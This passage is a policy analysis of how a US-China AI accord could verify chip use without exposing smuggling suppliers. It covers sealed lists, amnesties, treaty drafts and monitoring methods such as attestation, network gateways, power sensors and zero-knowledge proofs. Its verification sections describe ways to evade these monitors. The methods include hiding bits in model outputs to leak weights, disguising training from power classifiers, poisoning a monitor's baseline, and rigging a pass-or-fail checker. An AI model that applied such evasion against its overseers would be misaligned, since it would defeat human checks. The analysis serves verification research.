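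Washington could make the promise easier to check by sealing a list of the companies it suspects before it receives China's list. If it later acted against one of them, it could open that entry to show that it had suspected the company before seeing China's list. This would not help with companies that investigators came to suspect afterwards by other means. Intelligence agencies might also refuse to open an entry that could expose a source.

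How long the promise lasted would depend partly on its legal form. A president can order BIS and federal prosecutors not to use the data, and the next president can cancel the order. Federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a promise about smuggling in 2026 would have to last until 2031, but a new president takes office in January 2029.

A treaty would seem more durable, but it would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could still override it domestically by passing a later law, and the United States has left arms treaties before, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

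The strongest limit would be an act of Congress that barred BIS and prosecutors from using the declarations. A president could not cancel it alone, though a later Congress could repeal it. Federal law has long protected individual census answers in a similar way, but in 1942 Congress suspended that protection for the war, and the Census Bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. Beijing would have to assume that a crisis over Taiwan could lead Congress to lift the protection for chip declarations too.

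For these reasons, Beijing would probably value Washington's promise most as a backup to a declaration that already hid who supplied the chips. If the declaration left out serial numbers and dealers' names, Washington would gain less by breaking the promise.

### An amnesty for chips already in China

Under an amnesty, Washington would treat smuggled chips as lawful once China had declared them. BIS would authorize repairs and other services that General Prohibition 10 now makes risky, and would not penalize the owners. A broader amnesty would also cover the people who sold the chips. Under either version, China would have less to lose by declaring honestly, and nothing would be hidden from Washington.

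In the earlier example, China was better off leaving smuggled chips out of its declaration if the chance of discovery was below one in four. If an amnesty halved the harm to China from exposure, that threshold would fall to one in seven.

An amnesty would reward smuggling to some extent. Companies that had bought restricted chips would keep them with Washington's permission, while competitors that had obeyed the rules would have spent their money on H20s. Buyers might also expect a second amnesty and keep smuggling. If Washington announced the terms in advance, buyers would rush to import chips before the deadline, as Chinese companies did with memory before the memory controls took effect.

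Washington could limit the reward by restricting the amnesty to chips that had arrived before the announcement. But purchase dates are unreliable, and officials would need serial numbers to check them. A strict cutoff would therefore require China to reveal the details that the amnesty was meant to make less dangerous to disclose.

Limiting the amnesty by chip model would be easier. China can already buy the H200, a better chip than the H100, under license, so pardoning the owners of H100s would concede fairly little. Legalizing smuggled B200s would concede more, because China still cannot buy them legally.

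An amnesty would be harder to extend to the sellers, whom Beijing most needs to protect, because American prosecutors can reach them. Covering them could mean dropping charges like those in the Supermicro case, which goes to trial in March. An administration of either party seems unlikely to agree to that, especially for American citizens.

If a president did agree, part of the amnesty could be permanent, because neither Congress nor a later president can revoke a pardon. Presidents can pardon whole classes of people for federal crimes, as Jimmy Carter did in 1977 for men who had evaded the Vietnam draft. But a pardon covers only crimes already committed and would not stop BIS from adding the same people to the Entity List.

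The protection for servicing the chips would be easier to reverse, because BIS could withdraw its authorization at any time. But it would only have to last a few years, the typical useful life of an AI chip, so it would be easier to believe than a promise never to use the data.

### Fewer controls in return for verified use

Beijing would have less reason to protect smugglers if its companies could buy the same chips lawfully, because exposing a smuggling route would then do China less harm. Baker and colleagues hope that reliable checks on how the chips are used would make lawful sales possible. Such sales would not hide anything from Washington.

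Such a trade would need more verification than a simple list, because Washington would want proof that the military was not using the chips. Harack and colleagues think agreements to share AI chips can be verified today if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. They expect better technology to improve verification only marginally over the next few years. Their view is more cautious than Baker and colleagues', and it means the trade would depend largely on how much risk Washington would accept.

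Washington has already bargained over its export controls. Newsday reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the July 2025 return of Nvidia's chips to the Chinese market with an agreement on rare earth magnets. The administration then took a 15% share of the sales, and Fortune (2025) wrote that this arrangement had turned the control system into "something like a bargaining chip". Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested extending the arrangement to other industries.

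It is less certain that Beijing wants what Washington would offer. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) says that after Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow sales of better chips, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to restrict purchases of some of them and exclude them from subsidy programs. RANE (2025) had reported that Beijing was pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own chips. Washington would find it harder to loosen controls on memory than on finished chips, because memory would help China do without American suppliers altogether.

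China would also have to consider how quickly the controls change. Washington reversed itself on the H20 twice in 2025, and neither reversal needed a vote in Congress. Some members of both parties oppose such deals. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House China committee, said that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips" (Burnaby Now). The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, questioned the legal basis of the 15% deal (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A later Congress could write the controls into law, which would prevent a president who had promised China more chips from licensing them.

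The United States would also face a risk. If China broke the accord, Washington could stop new shipments but could not get back the chips already sold.

Both sides could risk less by trading in steps, as Philippe and colleagues suggest for North Korea. Neither would then have to give up everything before finding out whether the other kept its word. Suppose China sealed its list, and Washington licensed 50,000 H200s each time inspectors had checked another tenth of it. If the deal collapsed after three steps, China would have exposed 30% of its list and received 150,000 chips.

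### How treaty drafts treat chips and export controls

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would create a registry of chip locations, and countries would mostly bring existing chips under monitoring by declaring them when they joined. Only three of the eight include export controls on AI chips, and only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade. The comparison covers technical measures but not legal ones, so it does not show how many proposals restrict what governments may do with the data.

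The MIRI draft has no such restriction on enforcing national laws, and no amnesty. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to register its chip clusters by location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It would then have to update the register every 90 days. An appendix calls for monitoring smuggling networks and chip repair shops. It also suggests domestic police run sting operations against sellers and says they may share the results with the international verification effort. If China did all of this, Washington could learn more about smuggling than it would from the register alone.

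But the draft would also remove much of the reason for smuggling. Member countries would approve AI chip sales to one another by default, while tracking every transfer, and would deny sales to non-members by default. Each transfer of chipmaking machines would instead need the consent of the whole executive council, so Washington could keep blocking them. The draft's reason for the stricter rule is that chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a factory could keep making them long after its owner had left the agreement.

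The order of the steps could be a problem for Beijing. An appendix sketches one possible path in six stages. In the second, the United States and China would begin confidential annual disclosures of the hardware behind their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. The rule favoring chip sales would come only in the fourth, with the full agreement. Until then, China would be disclosing its hardware while BIS enforced the present controls.

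A country that wanted to leave would also have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, remove or disable all its large chip clusters, including those it had bought lawfully. China might accept these terms if it feared superintelligence as much as the MIRI researchers do, but it probably wouldn't accept them in a more modest accord.

### The case against a bargain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Washington should not make any such deal. They expect China to sign and then cheat, while American law forces American companies to comply. They also think Beijing wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing the leader. They want the United States and its allies to deny China as much as possible, including chips, cloud access and trained talent. Their proposed controls would cover "the chips already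 in the wild", which leaves no room for an amnesty.

Sealed lists would not answer critics' main objection, because a government that intended to cheat would leave its secret chips off the list before sealing it, and opening random entries would never reveal them. Anyone who thinks China is likely to do this has good reason to reject a trade in which Washington ships chips first and checks later.

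The article's claim that AI cannot be inspected goes too far. It denies that computing time, model weights or talent can be inspected or capped, but it also says that gaps in enforcement are most visible in hardware, and its own strategy depends on controlling that hardware. According to a note in the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains both statements. If officials can track chips well enough to deny them to China, inspectors with access to data centers should be able to count at least the large clusters.

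Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. They take this as a reason to tighten export controls now. It could equally be a reason to trade them away soon, since China will offer less for their removal as its own industry improves.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) raise a milder objection in the Brookings Institution paper *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the AI talks to remain an exchange of technical advice, with export controls handled separately. They reject giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They note that McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, also thinks the AI talks should leave those controls out.

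This advice is sensible for the dialogue the two governments have now. Export controls could easily dominate the meetings, and American enforcers gain little from the talks because neither side declares its chips. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington should not use safety talks to pursue the aims of its export controls, a restraint Beijing would presumably welcome.

If an AI accord required declarations of chips and computing power but did not mention export controls, American officials would be free to use the declarations to enforce those controls. To prevent that, negotiators would have to write a clause about export controls into the accord.

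## Can monitoring equipment check AI training without revealing where the chips came from?

A clause restricting American use of the data would matter less if the monitoring equipment never recorded where a chip came from. Most equipment researchers have proposed doesn't need to record this, because a limit on training concerns what the chips compute, not who sold them.

Some designs could still reveal a chip's origin as a side effect. A unique key or serial number can lead investigators to the first buyer. The chip's model alone can show that it was smuggled, as with the B200.

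### A chip that signs its own report

In attestation, a chip reports what software it is running and signs the report:

1. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old report.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware and puts it in a report with the random number.
3. It signs the report with a secret key fixed in the processor at the factory.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the chip's public key, and checks a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

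Nvidia introduced this for its data-center chips with the H100. Each chip has its own key and certificate, so all its reports lead to the same certificate. Nvidia issued that certificate and could presumably match it to a serial number and a first buyer. The location-tracking proposals that Beijing objected to depend on such a match.

Nvidia's standard checking software also queries an Nvidia server to confirm that the certificate is still valid. A Chinese data center that allowed routine checks could therefore reveal to an American company which chips it had. An accord would have to replace that query with an on-site check.

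With a group signature, a chip can attest that it belongs to a set of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. Intel has shipped processors with such a scheme. In some versions, a chip uses the same pseudonym throughout one inspection and a different one in the next, so inspectors could count the chips without being able to trace them. Nvidia's existing chips have ordinary keys, so a neutral office would have to check each chip's certificate once and replace it with an anonymous credential. That office would see every chip's identity.

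The more basic problem is that neither government would fully trust the other's hardware. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems and say insecure chips may have to be replaced. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. China's A100s predate Nvidia's system, and Washington would have to trust a Chinese manufacturer's certificates for Huawei's chips.

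### Taps on the data center's connection

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so it works with any brand of chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world. A secretly trained model is of little use to its owner if neither the model nor its answers can leave the data center.

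The gateway would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the foreign inspectors, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the inspectors could pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility, where a computer would check whether the declared work explains it. If 0.1% of the records were false, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

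Each side needs to know that the other isn't using the gateway to send secret messages. An operator could hide data in the parts of a packet that software normally fills with arbitrary numbers, or in the timing of the packets. To prevent this, the gateway would overwrite those numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. It would generate the new numbers by combining a random value from each side's device. Each device would commit to its value before revealing it, so neither side could control the result. A passive optical splitter on the inspectors' line would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received. The operator could then confirm that only hashes had left, without trusting a foreign chip.

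The design's remaining weakness is in the AI's own answers. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the check has to tolerate small differences. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment the model produces. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 fragments a second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

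enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip serving customers and the operator controlling all the output. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues would reduce the first leak by making the re-run exact. One way is to use identical chips, but if a Chinese operator had trained on B200s, the sealed facility would need B200s too, and its equipment list would show that China had them. The facility could instead imitate the original chips in software, which is slower and would need more development. Or the operator could supply the chips from its own stock, inside China, with the labels covered.

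The gateway is still a design. Its inventors have simulated part of it in software but not tested the whole device in hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway also depends on guards and sensors to make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the building, and it is not meant to find undeclared data centers.

### Power sensors

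A sensor clamped around a power cable measures the current a chip draws, and the operator's software can't alter the reading. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test that recorded 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200 running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training from running a finished model, and from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stands out mainly because the chip updates the model's weights at the end of each step, which draws less power than the rest of the step.

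Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training. The most effective disguise combined small updates to a few added weights with long stretches of ordinary use. When the classifier had not been trained on this disguise, it caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28–69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work first and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the permitted work has to be recorded on the chip that inspectors will monitor, and the operator can spoil that recording. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340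 recorded stretches used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether, and nothing in its behavior on declared work showed that it had failed.

These methods have hardly been tried on other chips. Kimpson cites a study that reached 98% accuracy across nine types, but it used readings from the chips' own software, which an operator could forge. The tests also used one chip at a time, and nobody knows how well the methods would work in a cluster of thousands.

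Sensors are much worse at measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. Suppose the operator declares *C* operations a second, whose energy cost per operation could honestly be anywhere from *r*₁ to *r*₂. Let *u* be the uncertainty about the power the machine uses when idle, and *r*ₕ the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation. The meter cannot rule out hidden work of up to

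[(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *C* + *u*] / *r*ₕ operations a second,

as long as the chip has time for it. On an A100, a 16-bit operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers it multiplies. A hidden 8-bit operation can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, and idle power is uncertain by 41 watts.

Suppose an A100's declared work uses 42% of its 16-bit capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second. The operator can do that work using little power, but inspectors have to allow for it using much more. That difference leaves about 143 watts for hidden work, and uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts can power about 360 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. The chip has time for them because it does 8-bit operations twice as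 fast as 16-bit ones.

This is an upper limit. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41% of capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the limit would fall to 5.9% in the strictest case. For a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the most that could be hidden would fall from more than the whole cluster's normal capacity to the work of 590 chips.

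Power readings don't contain a serial number, and Nvidia couldn't identify a chip from its electrical quirks unless it had recorded them before the sale. But the readings could reveal the model. At its rated speed and power, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation and an H20 about 2.7. An inspector who knew the declared work and the electricity it used could often tell which of the two was in the rack, despite uncertainty about real efficiency. That could help Washington distinguish a lawful chip from a smuggled one.

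Detailed readings can also expose AI companies' secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's structure, its weights and even users' text from similar physical signals. An accord could reduce the risk by limiting how often the sensor takes readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the data, or about 39,000 readings a second instead of 10 million. Most of the useful signal is at low frequencies, but those frequencies may also reveal some of the secrets.

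### Re-running a sample of the work

A trusted cluster is a small group of computers that both sides guard. It could check a declared training run as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved copy.
2. The inspectors later choose a few intervals between copies at random.
3. The developer loads the first copy of each interval, the training data and the code into the trusted cluster, which has no connection to the outside.
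4. The cluster repeats the training steps and compares its result with the next saved copy.

The hashes would make it hard for the developer to invent the copies afterwards. The cluster used for re-running parts of the training could be small. If a 90-day run on 32,000 H100s produced 10,000 copies, re-running 60 of the intervals between them would take 0.6% of the original work, which about 190 H100s could do in 90 days. As with the sealed list, 60 random checks would very probably catch a developer who had falsified 5% of the intervals.

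Cankaya would keep the confidential data inside the monitored site and release only a pass or a fail, in a format agreed beforehand. Several computers from different suppliers would do the same check, so that one compromised machine could not change the result unnoticed. The developer would receive a copy of the output, and the computers' memory would be wiped. The result should also come out at a fixed time, because a computer could otherwise send a message by varying the delay.

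Even a single pass-or-fail result can leak secret information. A comment on the LessWrong post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a checking program that falsely reports a violation whenever it detects a certain training technique. An American program could similarly fail any site where it found a serial number from the Supermicro case. The false result would be overturned on appeal, but the United States would already have learned that the serial number was there. China could prevent this by never loading serial numbers into the cluster, since re-running a computation doesn't require them.

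A real failure would put more pressure on China. The cause might be cheating, a software fault or a stray error in a chip's memory. To find out which, Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures. If one of these disclosures let inspectors examine the original hardware, they might see the serial numbers after all. Negotiators who wanted to protect suppliers would have to settle this before the first failure.

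### What a zero-knowledge proof can show

A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer prove that it had trained a model as declared without letting anyone re-run the training. Training is a long series of additions and multiplications. The developer seals a record of every intermediate result, and the proof system turns the claim that each result follows from the earlier ones into equations about the sealed numbers. The inspector tests the equations at random points, and if any result is wrong, they will almost certainly fail. The developer mixes in random numbers so that the answers at those points reveal nothing about the record.

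The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) stops a trainer from secretly swapping the model's weights or changing its declared design. The auditor learns nothing about the sealed weights except that they satisfy the agreed conditions.

Such a proof would hide a chip's origin very well, because the arithmetic can be the same on a licensed H200, a smuggled B200 or a Huawei chip. But for the same reason, it cannot show that no other chips were running. If China proved that a declared run on 32,000 chips had obeyed the rules, the proof would be just as valid if another 100,000 chips were training a forbidden model elsewhere in the country. The declared work may also be faked. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed a zero-knowledge check of its answers with little computation, which would leave most of the declared computing power free for something else.

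Mathematics alone cannot supply the missing facts. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that some checks that depend on outside answers, such as a laboratory test of a secret molecule, cannot be zero-knowledge, even if the verifier has plenty of time, because the verifier has to reveal the molecule to request the test. The problem goes away if whoever gives the answer also signs it, since the prover can then show that a valid signed answer exists without revealing the answer.

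An inspector could provide one such outside answer by counting the chips in a building and signing the count. This would give the sealed totals described earlier the trustworthy figures they lacked. But inspectors cannot do this for buildings they don't know about.

### Which of these exist

Only some of this equipment is ready for use, and none of it has policed an agreement between rival states.

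| Method | Chips it works on | What it could reveal about origin | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Nvidia's H100 and later | The individual chip, with today's keys | In commercial use, unproven against a hostile state |
| Gateway taps | Any | The model, if re-runs need identical chips | Design, partly simulated |
| Power sensors | Tested on an H200 and A100s | Probably the model | Laboratory experiments |
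| Trusted clusters | Any that the cluster can reproduce | Little, if only a pass or fail comes out | Proposal, with related pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Any | Nothing beyond the proven statement | Research |

The closest thing to a trusted cluster in operation is a test that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August. It worked with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other partners to run confidential test questions on one of its Gemini models in a sealed environment, so that the company could not see the questions in advance. But all the parties wanted the test to succeed, and the stakes were far lower than in an arms control agreement.

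Ordinary inspection is closer to ready than monitoring equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data center visits as deployable now, though they are labor-intensive and don't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites auditing experts who consider the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring, to be not yet feasible. An accord signed next year would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors, who could see the labels on the machines unless someone covered them.

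### Counting chips exposes smuggling

All these methods monitor sites that inspectors already know about. To find unknown sites, an accord would need chip accounting, which compares chips produced with chips declared. Chip accounting works only if it detects smuggled chips.

Suppose Nvidia has made 10 million chips of the relevant kinds. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Owners outside China declare 8.9 million, another 100,000 have verifiably been destroyed, and 400,000 went to China under license. That leaves

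10,000,000 − 8,900,000 − 100,000 − 400,000 = 600,000 chips.

If China declares 1 million chips, the accounts balance, and Washington knows that 600,000 of them were smuggled. If China declares only its 400,000 licensed chips, the accounts don't balance, and Washington suspects a hidden stock of 600,000. Either way, Washington learns how many chips are missing from the lawful trade, and it has most of that information before China declares anything. It can also do the same subtraction for each buyer. A Malaysian cloud company that bought 5,000 chips and can show only 1,000 will have to explain the other 4,000.

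Nobody could do this calculation well today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A gap of several hundred thousand chips would go unnoticed among those. The calculation would need declarations from Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and many other countries, whose governments may be willing to share them with Washington.

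Nvidia and all the participating countries could hide part of the result by using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which compares lists without revealing them. They would learn only how many of Nvidia's serial numbers were missing from every country's list. If China had honestly listed its smuggled chips, that number could be close to zero, and Washington would learn neither how many chips had been smuggled nor who had sold them.

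This would protect China only as long as the totals matched. If 50,000 chips were missing, inspectors would want to know where they were last seen, which would mean looking up their buyers. Some gap is almost certain, because companies lose records and throw away broken hardware. Chinese companies that hid their purchases from Beijing would make it larger. The other countries would also have to keep their lists sealed, because Washington could redo most of the calculation from unsealed lists.

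### Starting with new chips

The accord could track only chips made after it took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of chip accounting could already work, because so few companies are involved. TSMC does nearly all of the advanced packaging for leading AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden older chips to be the first part of the accounting to fail.

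With a fresh start, China would not have to explain how it got its existing chips, and past dealers would be safer. But tracking new chips would expose China's future supply, which Beijing cares about most. If a new chip went to a company in Malaysia and then disappeared, the register would show which company had it last. BIS would learn more about current smuggling from this than from older chips with uncertain histories. China would therefore probably want lawful access to new chips in return for accepting tracking.

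Tracking would have to cover Chinese factories too, which would help Washington judge its controls on chipmaking machines and memory.

The accord would still not fully cover older chips. Inspectors could count and tag those at declared sites without recording serial numbers. For the rest, the accord would rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Hidden chips would break down over time and become a smaller share of the world's computing power. But at the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms mentioned earlier, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could become more dangerous even as it shrank. Three years from now, with half the chips broken, it could perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, which could achieve what takes about 1.4 × 10²⁷ today. Waiting for the old chips to wear out would be safe only if algorithms improved much more slowly.

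A start date would also have to be enforced. A newly smuggled H100 looks the same as one that was in China before that date, and telling them apart might require checking the serial number. The problem would be smaller for chip models launched after the start date, because any unregistered chip of those models would be a violation.

### Can the inspected side check what leaks?

Daley would judge monitoring systems by filterability, meaning how well they separate the compliance answer from all other information, rather than by their inventors' assurances. The inspected country should be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Before using a device, the two sides would state what kind of adversary it must resist and test what information it reveals. They would repeat the test with many queries and with other information available to the adversary, since individually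 harmless results may be harmful when combined.

By this standard, the gateway does well in theory, because the operator gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Ordinary attestation does badly, because China can see the certificate it hands over but not whether Nvidia looks up the buyer. Power sensors fall in between. China could inspect the sensor and limit its readings, but the inspectors might keep the recordings for years and analyze them again with better software. Daley warns that a country deciding how much to disclose has to consider what its rival's future systems could find in stored data.

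Seemingly unrelated information could also reveal where chips came from. Daley notes that records of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. They might also expose smuggled hardware, because a Chinese company can't easily send an H100 to Nvidia for repair. If one site left broken chips out of service for months while another replaced them in days, an analyst might guess which site had bought from a dealer.

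According to Daley, recent work on minimal disclosure has shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. This is evidence that engineers can test a device for leaks, but it doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could be filtered against a hostile state, which Daley calls a conjecture. No agreement between the two sides can restrict what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

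A measure of leakage would also have to account for American law, because the information that takes the most bits to convey is not always the most incriminating. In information theory, identifying one chip among 10 million reveals about 23 bits, while identifying one of eight possible models reveals at most three. But if the model is a B200, BIS could infer from those three bits that the chip was almost certainly smuggled, while it would learn nothing new from the serial number of a licensed H200. Engineers who minimized only the number of bits could therefore build a device that hid serial numbers but revealed the model. Negotiators would have to tell them which facts about a chip Washington could use against its seller, and Beijing may not want to explain that in much detail.
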